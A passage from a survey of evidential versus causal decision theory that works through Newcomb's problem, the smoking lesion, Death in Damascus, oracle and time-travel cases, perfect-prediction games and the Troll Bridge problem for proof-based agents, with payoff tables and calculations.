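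Skyrms tested this idea by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. The agent's credence that she will take both boxes rises while two-boxing has the higher expected value and falls while one-boxing does. Skyrms also assumed that the gap g closes as she becomes certain of either act. If she starts undecided, the gap is large, so she moves towards one-boxing. As she nears certainty that she will one-box, the gap falls below 0.001 and two-boxing looks better, so she moves back. She settles where the two acts have the same value, almost sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". If she starts nearly certain that she will take both boxes, she takes both. EDT and CDT therefore agree for some starting credences and not for others.

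Huttegger changes the second assumption. An agent can finish deliberating and still be undecided, so the gap needn't depend on how certain she is of her act. In Huttegger's model the gap closes as deliberation goes on. An undecided agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, as in Skyrms's model, but she doesn't stop when the acts have equal value. Her act is still some evidence about the box at that point, so she may have more to learn by thinking. As the gap keeps shrinking, two-boxing becomes better, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

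This result depends heavily on the assumption that the gap closes, because once an agent's act is no evidence about the box, EDT obviously tells her to take the extra $1,000. Huttegger claims that the gap closes only for agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices depend on nothing but their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they accept as correct. An agent who believes that the predictor understands how she decides better than she does can't see herself this way, and she may still take one box after she has thought of everything.

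But many versions of Newcomb's problem seem to put the agent in this position. In the practice rounds with play money, for instance, the predictor foresaw even choices made on a whim or at the last minute, so it plainly knew more than she could learn by introspection. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, goes further and makes it part of the problem's definition that nothing the participant knows may change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, not even that she feels initially inclined to take one box. By this definition, Huttegger's agent stops facing Newcomb's problem at some point while deliberating.

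Khan finds a different difficulty when she applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where Death waits for the agent in the city he predicted she would choose. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and leaving Damascus for Aleppo costs 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If Death is equally reliable whether she stays or flees, EDT in its simple form recommends staying, since fleeing lowers her payoff by 1 and Death will probably find her in either city. CDT's advice keeps changing here too, but on Joyce's version of it, she should use a chance device that makes her flee with probability 0.474.

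Let p be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and q the probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10p and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so they are equal when p + q = 0.9. Suppose that, as she deliberates, p and q move towards each other at the same rate until they meet. Their sum never changes, so its starting value determines what she does. If p starts at 0.01 and q at 0.99, they meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. If q starts at 0.80 instead, they meet at 0.405, where staying is worth 4.05 and fleeing 4.95, so she flees. To reach Joyce's answer, the two probabilities would have to approach each other in some other way and meet at just the right moment. In Newcomb's problem, how the probabilities meet doesn't matter, because the choice depends on the gap between them rather than their sum, and the agent two-boxes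 whenever that gap closes.

Khan concludes that the deliberative approach hasn't yet reconciled EDT with CDT. This counts against the hope that, with enough thought, an agent who follows EDT would always choose as a causal decision theorist does. It doesn't weaken the original defence of smoking, because the smoking lesion has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

### Paying for a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein designed their example so that self-knowledge can't rescue EDT. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to free their prisoner, John, or torture him. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, he sees a light in each of two rounds. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it landed tails, the probabilities are reversed. Each time John sees red, he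 may pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red, and he now sees a red light without knowing which round it is.

If he doesn't pay, his credence that they will torture him is 0.9. If he does pay, the lights may be red in both rounds, so that the second adds no evidence and the probability of torture is still 0.9. Alternatively, the first light was green and the second is red, so the two cancel out and the probability is 0.5. He can't rule out either possibility, so his credence is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying is evidence that he will go free, and EDT recommends it.

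One could object to the probabilities, because some philosophers hold that when John sees red, he learns only that he sees red at least once. His credence in torture is then about 0.84 whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the reverse. John can no longer have the same experience twice, and all the major views about such cases give the same figures. If he sees a dim red light, the probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does.

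It is easier to see where the difference comes from with a crowd. Take 4,000 prisoners, 1,000 for each result of the two coins, and count the ones who see a dim red light at some point:

| | First coin landed tails | First coin landed heads | Share who face torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Everybody pays on seeing red | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

When everybody pays, 180 prisoners who first saw a bright red light then see a dim red light instead of a dim green one. Half of them will go free, so adding them to the group that sees dim red makes that group's prospects look better. But the captors torture 2,000 of the 4,000 prisoners in both rows. The payers have spent money only to make a red light a less reliable sign of torture. Even if John has to pay in both rounds, EDT recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more to him than about $61.

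CDT tells John not to pay, because he can't affect the coin. Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but agrees with CDT here, because the coin doesn't depend on the output of John's decision procedure either. The example also needs no mysterious predictor, since John only has to know that he would choose the same way twice. A variant with twins removes the memory loss.

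The tickle defence doesn't seem to help. John's evidence about the other round is whether he actually pays in this one, and noticing an inclination to pay wouldn't replace that evidence. A more promising repair, adopted by some defenders of EDT, is to require that an act be ratifiable, which means that the agent would still prefer it if she supposed she had decided on it. If John supposes that he has decided to pay, he already expects to have paid in the other round, so he learns nothing more by handing over a dollar now. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that this requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they are sceptical of it because it sometimes rules out every act. In Death in Damascus, for example, the agent would regret either choice as soon as she had made it.

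A defender could also accept that John should pay, but this is harder to defend than one-boxing. People who take one box usually find a million dollars, so a one-boxer can claim that her policy works, even if she did nothing to put the money there. John can't claim the same for paying, because the captors torture payers just as often as they torture people who refuse.

### If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?

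The claim that one-boxing works is an old argument for EDT. Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers were asking why two-boxers weren't rich if they were so smart.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't. He points out that starting instead from the premise that the rational act is the one with the highest average return would assume what the argument is supposed to prove, because the average return given an act is its value under EDT.

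The same inference would support giving up cigarettes in the smoking lesion case. With the figures above, 80% of smokers have the lesion and only 20% of non-smokers do, but the non-smokers did not avoid it through good judgement.

Causal decision theorists similarly say that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem because the predictor offered them more. Wells illustrates this with a game in which the observer looks only at the player's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they are blue. Blue has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is far richer, but she gives up $1,000 a month, and Green could not have done any better. EDT recommends taking both boxes here, because each player already knows her own eye colour. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the player's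 brain for a property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. People with the property then get the chance of a million, as blue-eyed players did.

A defender of EDT can reply that eye colour is a bad comparison. A blue-eyed player who takes both boxes will usually get $1,001,000, so she can see that one-boxing gains her nothing. Hardly anyone with the brain property gets $1,001,000, because people who have it tend to take one box. The predictor rewards them for how they are going to choose, which is surely closer to rewarding their judgement than rewarding eye colour is. The two-boxer can grant this difference and still say that, by the time she chooses, she can't change which property she has. The average winnings don't settle whether this lack of control matters.

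### Equal opportunity

Wells thinks that we can learn something from people's winnings if they all had the same opportunities. So he looks for a fair game in which the two theories lead to different results. A fair coin has already decided whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent has to take the box, but she may either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. There would be no reason to pay, except that a predictor has forecast which she will do and set a light:

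- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is that she will pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tossed another coin to decide.

She can look at the light before she chooses, or she can pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, the expected values under EDT are these, leaving out the $2,000:

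| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| She sees that the light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| She sees that the light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She doesn't look | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

In the first row, paying for the box is evidence that the predictor forecast it, and if the light is on after that forecast, the box must hold the cheque. Taking the box for free would leave a one-third chance of the bill. In the second row, taking it for free would be conclusive evidence that the box holds the bill, while paying would leave a one-third chance of the cheque. So an EDT agent will pay $3,000 for the box whatever she sees. She knows this in advance and would rather take the box for free, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Both agents have the same chance of the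 cheque, because the first coin determined what was in the box before the predictor arrived.

A defender might say that the agent loses money only because she can't bind herself to look at the light and then take the box for free. Wells answers that the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either but still comes out ahead.

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports another objection from Ahmed, that comparing the two agents' winnings is unfair because they have different evidence about what will happen. At the first stage, one expects to follow EDT later and the other expects to follow CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein, who do not support EDT, also think that the two agents don't face the same problem. Weatherson points out that the objection would also apply to Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If it is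 unfair to compare people with different expectations, nobody can argue for EDT from the wealth of one-boxers.

Weatherson also has a game that avoids the objection. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin hears her and guesses how it landed. The demon is an excellent predictor of the player's plan, which covers what she would say in either case. Her payoffs depend on the guess:

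| | The demon guesses heads | The demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, an agent who follows EDT reasons that if she says "Up", the demon will have predicted that she says it in both cases. It will have learned nothing about the coin and will guess at random, so she can expect 34. If she says "Down", the demon will have predicted that too and will guess tails, and she will get 44, so she says "Down". But because she says "Up" only after heads, the demon always guesses correctly when the coin lands heads, and she gets 40 instead of an even chance of 400. Her average over many games is 42. Under Gallow's version of CDT, she would say "Up" both times and average 127.

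Weatherson doesn't offer this as an argument against EDT. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, EDT does better on average than Gallow's theory. But the two theories disagree only when the coin has landed tails, and in that case neither uses this number. Average winnings measure which theory would have been best to have from the start, while EDT and CDT both tell an agent to choose by what is at stake from now on. Weatherson concludes that a defender of EDT can't consistently argue from the fact that one-boxers end up richer. Someone who thinks an agent should follow the plan that would have been best at the start can still use that argument.

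### Two models from 2026

Sjölander complains that philosophers often say one decision theory does better than another without saying what "better" means. Sjölander therefore writes decision problems as systems of equations, in which each variable depends on its causes and on a random term that varies between people. One of the variables is the decision theory a person follows. Sjölander measures how good a theory is by what people would get on average if a policy-maker could make them all follow it, perhaps through education.

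For the smoking lesion, CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure, provided that people's beliefs about the relevant averages are correct and that their theory affects their welfare only through what they do. Suppose half the population in the example above has the lesion. If everyone learns EDT and abstains, each person gets good news, but half still have the lesion, cancer is no less common, and the average is −50. If everyone learns CDT and smokes, the average is −40.

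The equations also support something like the tickle defence. In Sjölander's model, the theory a person follows and her beliefs about the world determine what a follower of EDT or CDT does, so the lesion can influence only people who follow neither theory, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion must come from them. The model's EDT agents ignore this and use the figures for the whole population. An agent who also took into account that she follows EDT would have good reason to think that her abstaining is no evidence about whether she has the lesion, and EDT would then recommend smoking.

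Newcomb's problem comes out differently, because the predictor may be able to detect which theory a person follows. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would go up if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT leads to higher average winnings when

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

and EDT does when Δ is larger. If the predictor relies on things like age and education, which a change of decision theory wouldn't alter, Δ is zero and two-boxers are $1,000 better off. If it can read the person's theory from her brain or her eye movements, Δ could be 0.8, and the averages would be $900,000 for EDT and $101,000 for CDT. A predictor could have the same record in both cases, so its record alone doesn't show whether people would get richer by learning to take one box.

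A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. Teaching people EDT before the predictor examines them would help cause the million to be there, so when Δ is above 0.001, a policy-maker who followed CDT would teach them EDT. It doesn't follow that a person standing in front of the boxes should take only one. Sjölander's measure ranks theories by the effects of adopting them, but the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is mainly about what to do when it is too late for adopting a theory to affect what is in the boxes.

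Neal also thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works, but he discusses only the choice itself. He argues that a predictor could be moderately accurate today by using statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics. That accuracy is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but Neal thinks that once the method is clear, the rational choice is plainly to take both boxes.

Near-perfect accuracy is another matter. Neal argues that the predictor could achieve it only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology. On a functionalist view of consciousness, on which the right kind of processing is enough for a conscious mind, the simulation would itself be a conscious person who couldn't tell that she was a simulation. A participant would have to consider that she might be the simulated one, whose choice decides whether the predictor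 fills the box. Suppose she gives this a probability of s, and cares about the real participant's winnings as if they were her own. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes a gain of $1,000,000, and if she is the real participant, it costs $1,000. So

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

and one-boxing is better whenever s is above about 0.001. CDT recommends it, with no appeal to good news.

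If Neal is right that only a simulation could be so accurate, part of the appeal of one-boxing with a near-perfect predictor may come from a causal route that the usual story leaves out. But a defender of EDT can insist on the usual story, in which the agent knows that she is the real participant and that the box is already full or empty. Under CDT, she should then once again take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is. Under EDT, she should take one, and she can't cite the smoking lesion as a reason to refuse unless knowing her own mind would stop her choice from being evidence here too.

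## What happens when the agent already knows part of the history?

An agent can stop her choice from being evidence about the past by knowing her own mind. In Newcomb's problem, she can do this more simply by looking in the box. In a variant that goes back to Gibbard and Harper, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses.

### Transparent boxes

Suppose the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it forecasts that she will take that box alone. If she plans to take only that box when she sees it is empty, and both boxes when she sees the million, any forecast will be wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this problem by having the predictor forecast only what she would do on seeing the million, and fill the box if it expects her to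 leave the $1,000. The predictor can then forecast correctly whatever she plans.

Whether the agent sees the million or an empty box, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. CDT recommends taking both in either case, and so does EDT, because her act is no longer evidence about the contents once she has seen them.

MacDermott and colleagues show this with a diagram in which arrows stand for causal influence. In the diagram, the agent's decision rule determines her act and also influences the forecast. When she can't see into the box, her act is evidence about her rule, the rule is evidence about the forecast, and the forecast determines the payoff. Once she knows the forecast, learning about her rule adds nothing.

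With a 99% reliable predictor, agents who reason this way average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent who had committed in advance to taking only one box if she saw the million would average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An EDT agent would therefore pay to commit herself before looking, and regret the commitment after looking.

An "updateless" version of EDT recommends one-boxing even if the agent has made no commitment. It ranks decision rules by the average payoff given each rule, without conditioning on what the agent has seen. The agent then leaves the $1,000 behind although she can see the million beside it. She can't defend this as choosing the better of the histories still open to her, because the case for her rule depends partly on histories with an empty box, and she can see that the box is full.

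Di Lavore and Román reach a different conclusion, using a calculus for EDT that treats both the story and the act as constraints on a model. They claim that EDT still recommends one-boxing when the boxes are transparent, by the same reasoning as in the ordinary problem. The difference seems to come from what they condition on. Their general recipe constrains the model to one act at a time and averages the utility over whatever remains. It has no separate step that constrains the box to the contents the agent sees, so it ranks her acts much as it would if she hadn't looked.

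We can add that step using a later paper. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, work through Newcomb's problem line by line, deleting the histories that conflict with each observation. In one version the prizes are $10 and $1 and the predictor is right 80% of the time. Each matched history keeps a weight of 0.2 and each mismatched one a weight of 0.05. If the agent can't see the prize, one box is worth $8 and both are worth $3. Now let her see the $10. Two histories remain:

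| History | Weight | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the $10 and takes one box | 0.2 | $10 |
| She sees the $10 and takes both | 0.05 | $11 |

Two-boxing is better by $1, which agrees with MacDermott and colleagues. The weights show that she will probably take one box, but they no longer affect the comparison because each act now leads to a single payoff.

With a perfect predictor, the second row has a weight of zero. EDT's value for two-boxing is then undefined, because it is an average over histories with a total weight of zero. So EDT doesn't rank two-boxing below one-boxing.

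Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025), in *Partial Markov Categories*, attribute apparent paradoxes like Newcomb's to ordinary probability notation, which leaves the underlying model implicit. This fits the disagreement about transparent boxes, which goes away once we specify whether the agent conditions on what she sees, though specifying this doesn't tell us whether she should. *Monoidal Context Theory* (2024) claims only that a formal treatment moves the controversy over Newcomb's problem to a more basic question, whether we may use the agent's act to reason about the predictor without a causal link.

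### News from an oracle

Looking in the box destroys the evidential link between act and past, but other information can create such a link. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) imagines that you and your sister each have a Christmas present, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. You are about to decorate one of them with a sticker when an oracle who can see the future tells you that the present you will decorate contains the toy.

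Before the oracle speaks, there are four equally likely histories, and where you put the sticker is no evidence about who got the toy. The oracle's report rules out two of them. In one remaining history, your present has the sticker and the toy, and in the other, your sister's has both. According to EDT, you should now put the sticker on your own present, and even pay to do so. According to CDT, neither placement is better, because the sticker doesn't move the toy. Gallow asks us to imagine watching someone else make the choice after we have looked inside the presents. Paying $90 to place a sticker would then look like a waste of money.

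Foreknowledge also causes trouble for CDT. Suppose a $50 ticket pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle reports that it will land tails. EDT values the ticket at −$50. A causal decision theorist who uses the coin's objective chances values it at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so by her theory she should buy a ticket she knows will lose. Gallow solves this by holding fixed how the coin lands, even though the toss is still in the future, because buying the ticket doesn't affect it, and the two theories then agree.

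They differ again when the act does affect the outcome. Suppose a pauper must fight in a battle tomorrow. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't. The oracle tells him that he will survive. His life is worth 100 to him and his savings 10. If he is certain that the oracle is right, he survives in every history he still considers possible, so EDT recommends going without armour, which is worth 110, over buying it, which is worth 100.

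This is the same argument as the one for staying out of the bomb shelter, except that an oracle supplies the premise. Gallow thinks it rests on confusing knowing that you will survive with knowing that you will survive whatever you do. If the pauper buys armour and lives, the armour probably saved him. CDT recommends buying armour if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it, and otherwise recommends saving the money. Gallow counts this instability as a fault in CDT and thinks the pauper should buy the armour regardless.

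EDT's advice becomes more sensible if the oracle makes mistakes. Suppose the oracle gives the wrong report in a fixed share of cases, whether the person will live or die:

| Share of wrong reports | Value of going without armour | Value of buying armour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 100 |
| 1% | 101.7 | 99.9 |
| 2% | 94.5 | 99.8 |

With a 2% error rate, a report of survival is much less convincing for an unarmoured man, because so many unarmoured men die that even that low rate produces a fair number of false reports. With a 1% error rate, under EDT he should still keep his savings, although he could die either way.

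### Time travel and the grandfather case

A time traveller can know part of the history because he has already lived through what follows it. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), David Lewis described Tim, who travels back to kill his grandfather before the man has any children. Tim has practised, and he has a good rifle and a clear shot. But he fails, because there is only one past, and Tim wouldn't exist if his grandfather hadn't lived to have children.

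Lewis thought that Tim can kill his grandfather in one sense and can't in another. Killing him is compatible with Tim's skill, his rifle and the range, but not with those facts together with the grandfather's later life. Tim could fail for an ordinary reason, such as missing, losing his nerve or hearing a noise at the wrong moment, without any force protecting his grandfather.

Consistency rules out a history in which Tim succeeds and leaves all of these failures possible. To decide whether trying is a good idea, Tim also needs to know how likely each one is. A natural proposal is to keep their ordinary proportions. For each kind of failure f,

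P(f | he tries and fails) = P(f | he tries) / P(he fails | he tries)

where the probabilities on the right are those for an ordinary marksman. Suppose such a marksman kills his target 95% of the time, misses 4% of the time, and has the rifle explode in his hands 1% of the time. Given that Tim fails, the probability of a miss is 80% and that of an explosion is 20%. An EDT agent who is certain that the grandfather survived should therefore regard firing as very dangerous, although there is nothing wrong with the rifle. The zero for success comes from consistency, but the 20% comes from ordinary beliefs about rifles and an assumption about how to rescale them.

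*The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) quotes a case from the philosopher Nikk Effingham in which a time traveller brings useful information. Effingham's future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and says that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the past, so war looks likely. But if you hypnotise the present Effingham into believing that a war has happened, poison him with polonium and send him back in time, the visit has an explanation without a war, and everyone else lives. Effingham thinks it would be rational to do this.

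Poisoning Effingham looks like a clear case of managing the news, but it also helps to make the visitor's report the result of a hoax rather than a war. So, as Bourne and Caddick Bourne point out, the usual contrast between shaping one's evidence and influencing its source appears not to hold here.

The collapse is only partial, because the poisoning is a cause of the report but doesn't prevent a war. Imagine 1,000 possible histories, 10 of which contain a war that sends a survivor back. If you would never stage the hoax, visits occur only in those 10. If you would stage it, suppose that visits also occur in 90 peaceful histories and that the 10 wars still happen. The chance of war given a visit is then 10% instead of 100%, so EDT recommends the hoax. But there are 10 wars in both cases. As with the prisoner who paid for red lights, the policy makes a bad sign less reliable without making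 the bad outcome rarer.

The figure of 90 was also invented. A peaceful history with a visit and a hoax is consistent, but so is a peaceful history with neither. If only one of the peaceful histories contained a hoax, the chance of war given a visit would still be about 91%. You would then be poisoning a man for a small chance that the war was made up. Consistency doesn't determine how often these loops occur, just as it didn't determine how often rifles explode.

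Effingham believes that a causal decision theorist can support the hoax for causal reasons. Price draws the stronger conclusion that foreknowledge reveals a fault in causal decision theory itself. Bourne and Caddick Bourne say both rely on the claim that causal dependence is sensitive to what we have reason to believe will happen. They find neither position compelling, and think a causal decision theorist can coherently keep the usual advice. On their view, someone who misses out on riches in a Newcomb problem may look absurd without being irrational. This plausibly explains why each side finds the other ridiculous, but it isn't meant to settle what anyone should do.

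### Games with perfect prediction

In all these cases only one agent has unusual knowledge. The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny, with Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, studied games in which every player foresees the outcome perfectly and knows that the others do too. They find their solution, the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, by eliminating outcomes that couldn't happen if the players had foreseen them.

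Here is a small game of this kind. Ann can stop, which gives her and Bob $1 each, or pass the decision to Bob. If she passes, Bob can share or grab:

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | $1 | $1 |
| Ann passes, and Bob shares | $2 | $2 |
| Ann passes, and Bob grabs | $0 | $3 |

The standard method starts at the end. Bob would grab, since $3 is more than $2. Ann expects this and stops, so they get $1 each.

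Fourny's method starts with Ann:

1. Ann can guarantee herself $1 by stopping.
2. If she foresaw that Bob would grab, she would stop, and Bob would never get the chance. So no one could correctly foresee that outcome, and we eliminate it.
3. Two outcomes remain. Ann prefers $2 to $1, so she passes, and Bob shares.

Fourny and his co-authors prove that this solution exists and is unique in finite games where players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

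Bob is in much the same position as the agent with transparent boxes. He can see that Ann has passed, and he could now grab $3. If Ann were only 99% reliable, an EDT agent in his place would condition on her having passed, and grab. The elimination procedure rules out grabbing only because perfect foresight gives it zero probability. Grabbing is consistent with the rules of the game, the laws of nature and everything Bob has seen, and conflicts only with the assumption that Ann is rational and foresees everything. If Bob grabbed the $3, he would show that this assumption was false.

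### Acts of probability zero

Whether Bob should grab depends on what his payoff would be if he did. But if he is certain that he won't grab, V(grab) is undefined, so EDT can't evaluate the act.

In Gallow's example, you can take $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that you will take the $1. You should take the $100, but if you are certain that the oracle is right, V($100) is undefined and EDT can't recommend it. Gallow advises deliberating anyway. As you begin to favour the $100, you gain evidence that the oracle was wrong or that you have misremembered the prophecy. A tiny doubt is enough for EDT to recommend the $100. Even if you give taking it a probability of one in a million, its value is $100, because V(A) depends on what happens given the act, not on how likely the act is.

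That works because nobody doubts what taking $100 would get you. In other cases, the value of the unlikely act depends on why it might happen. Paul Christiano, who defends EDT, discussed the problem of conditioning on impossible acts in 2018, and there are several ways of trying to solve it.

One repair is to give every act some probability by having the agent occasionally let a random device choose. This is common in machine learning, where it is called exploration. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is otherwise sure to take one box, and that the predictor forecasts her deliberate choices with 90% reliability but can't foresee the device's choices. If she takes both boxes, the device must have chosen, and the opaque box is still 90% likely to be full. One-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000, so EDT recommends switching to two-boxing. If she is otherwise sure to take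 both, the opaque box is 10% likely to be full whichever act she performs, and two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more. The repair gives both acts a value, but it also removes the correlation that made EDT recommend one-boxing.

Another repair treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The agent can then have a credence about the million given two-boxing even if she is certain that she won't two-box. But the usual rules of probability barely constrain such credences. Suppose someone is certain that she will take $5 from a table rather than $10. She could coherently believe that she would get nothing given that she reached for the $10. She would then take the $5 and never see any evidence that she was wrong about the $10.

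A third option is that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to her own acts while deliberating. This avoids the zero probability, but she still needs a source for her conditional probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's record can supply them. The woman with $5 and $10 in front of her would have to rely on her general knowledge of what happens when people pick up money, which is sensible but goes beyond the formula.

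### Troll Bridge

Agents that reason by mathematical proof face a version of this problem even when they assign no probabilities. Abram Demski described an example in *Troll Bridge* (2019), crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes −10. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and its logical system is inconsistent, meaning that one can prove a contradiction in it.

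Suppose the system is ordinary arithmetic, which almost all mathematicians believe is consistent. The bridge is then safe. In a simplified version, the agent's program spends a long but finite time searching for a proof that crossing gets the agent 10. The agent crosses if the program finds one and otherwise stays.

The argument also needs Löb's theorem. If one can prove in arithmetic that a certain statement is true if it is provable, then one can prove the statement itself. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge explodes". We can reason within arithmetic as follows:

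1. Suppose that P is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gets it 10. By assumption, there is also a proof that crossing gets it −10. Together these prove that the agent doesn't cross.
3. But it does cross, and we can prove this by running its program step by step.
4. So arithmetic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
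5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

If arithmetic is consistent, the agent can't also find a proof that crossing gets it 10. If it did, it would cross, and steps 2 and 3 would yield a contradiction. So it doesn't cross, even though the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

In the weak sense of "if" that Dummett found in the fatalist's argument, the conditional P is true simply because the agent doesn't cross. But the agent proved P by valid steps, not just by noticing that it will stay.

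Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion. Crossing would be a symptom of a hidden fault in the agent, not the cause of that fault. On this reading, the proof-based agent behaves like one that follows EDT. A causal decision theorist could treat the consistency of arithmetic as fixed. If her credence that arithmetic is inconsistent is p, crossing is worth 10 − 20p, so she should cross if p is less than one-half.

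Some repairs used elsewhere don't help. One makes the agent do any act that it proves it won't do, so a consistent agent never finds such a proof. The argument still works, because if the agent crosses for this reason, there is a proof that it doesn't cross, and running its program proves that it does. Arithmetic is again inconsistent, so the bridge explodes.

We could instead give the agent's system an axiom saying that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. If the troll still checks only ordinary arithmetic, the agent can prove that the bridge is safe, so it crosses. But if the troll checks the new system, the problem returns, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The same happens with any further axioms if the troll checks the system that includes them.

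If the agent sometimes crossed at random, it could learn from experience that the bridge is safe. However, a different troll might blow up the bridge only when the agent crosses at random. The agent would then see an explosion every time it experimented, so it would learn to avoid a bridge that is safe to cross on purpose.

The most direct repair is to hold arithmetic fixed and ask what would happen if the program's output were "cross". The bridge would be safe, so the agent should cross. This is close to functional decision theory. But the program's actual output is a fact of arithmetic, so the agent has to suppose that that one fact is different while the rest stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could find out what would follow from such a supposition.
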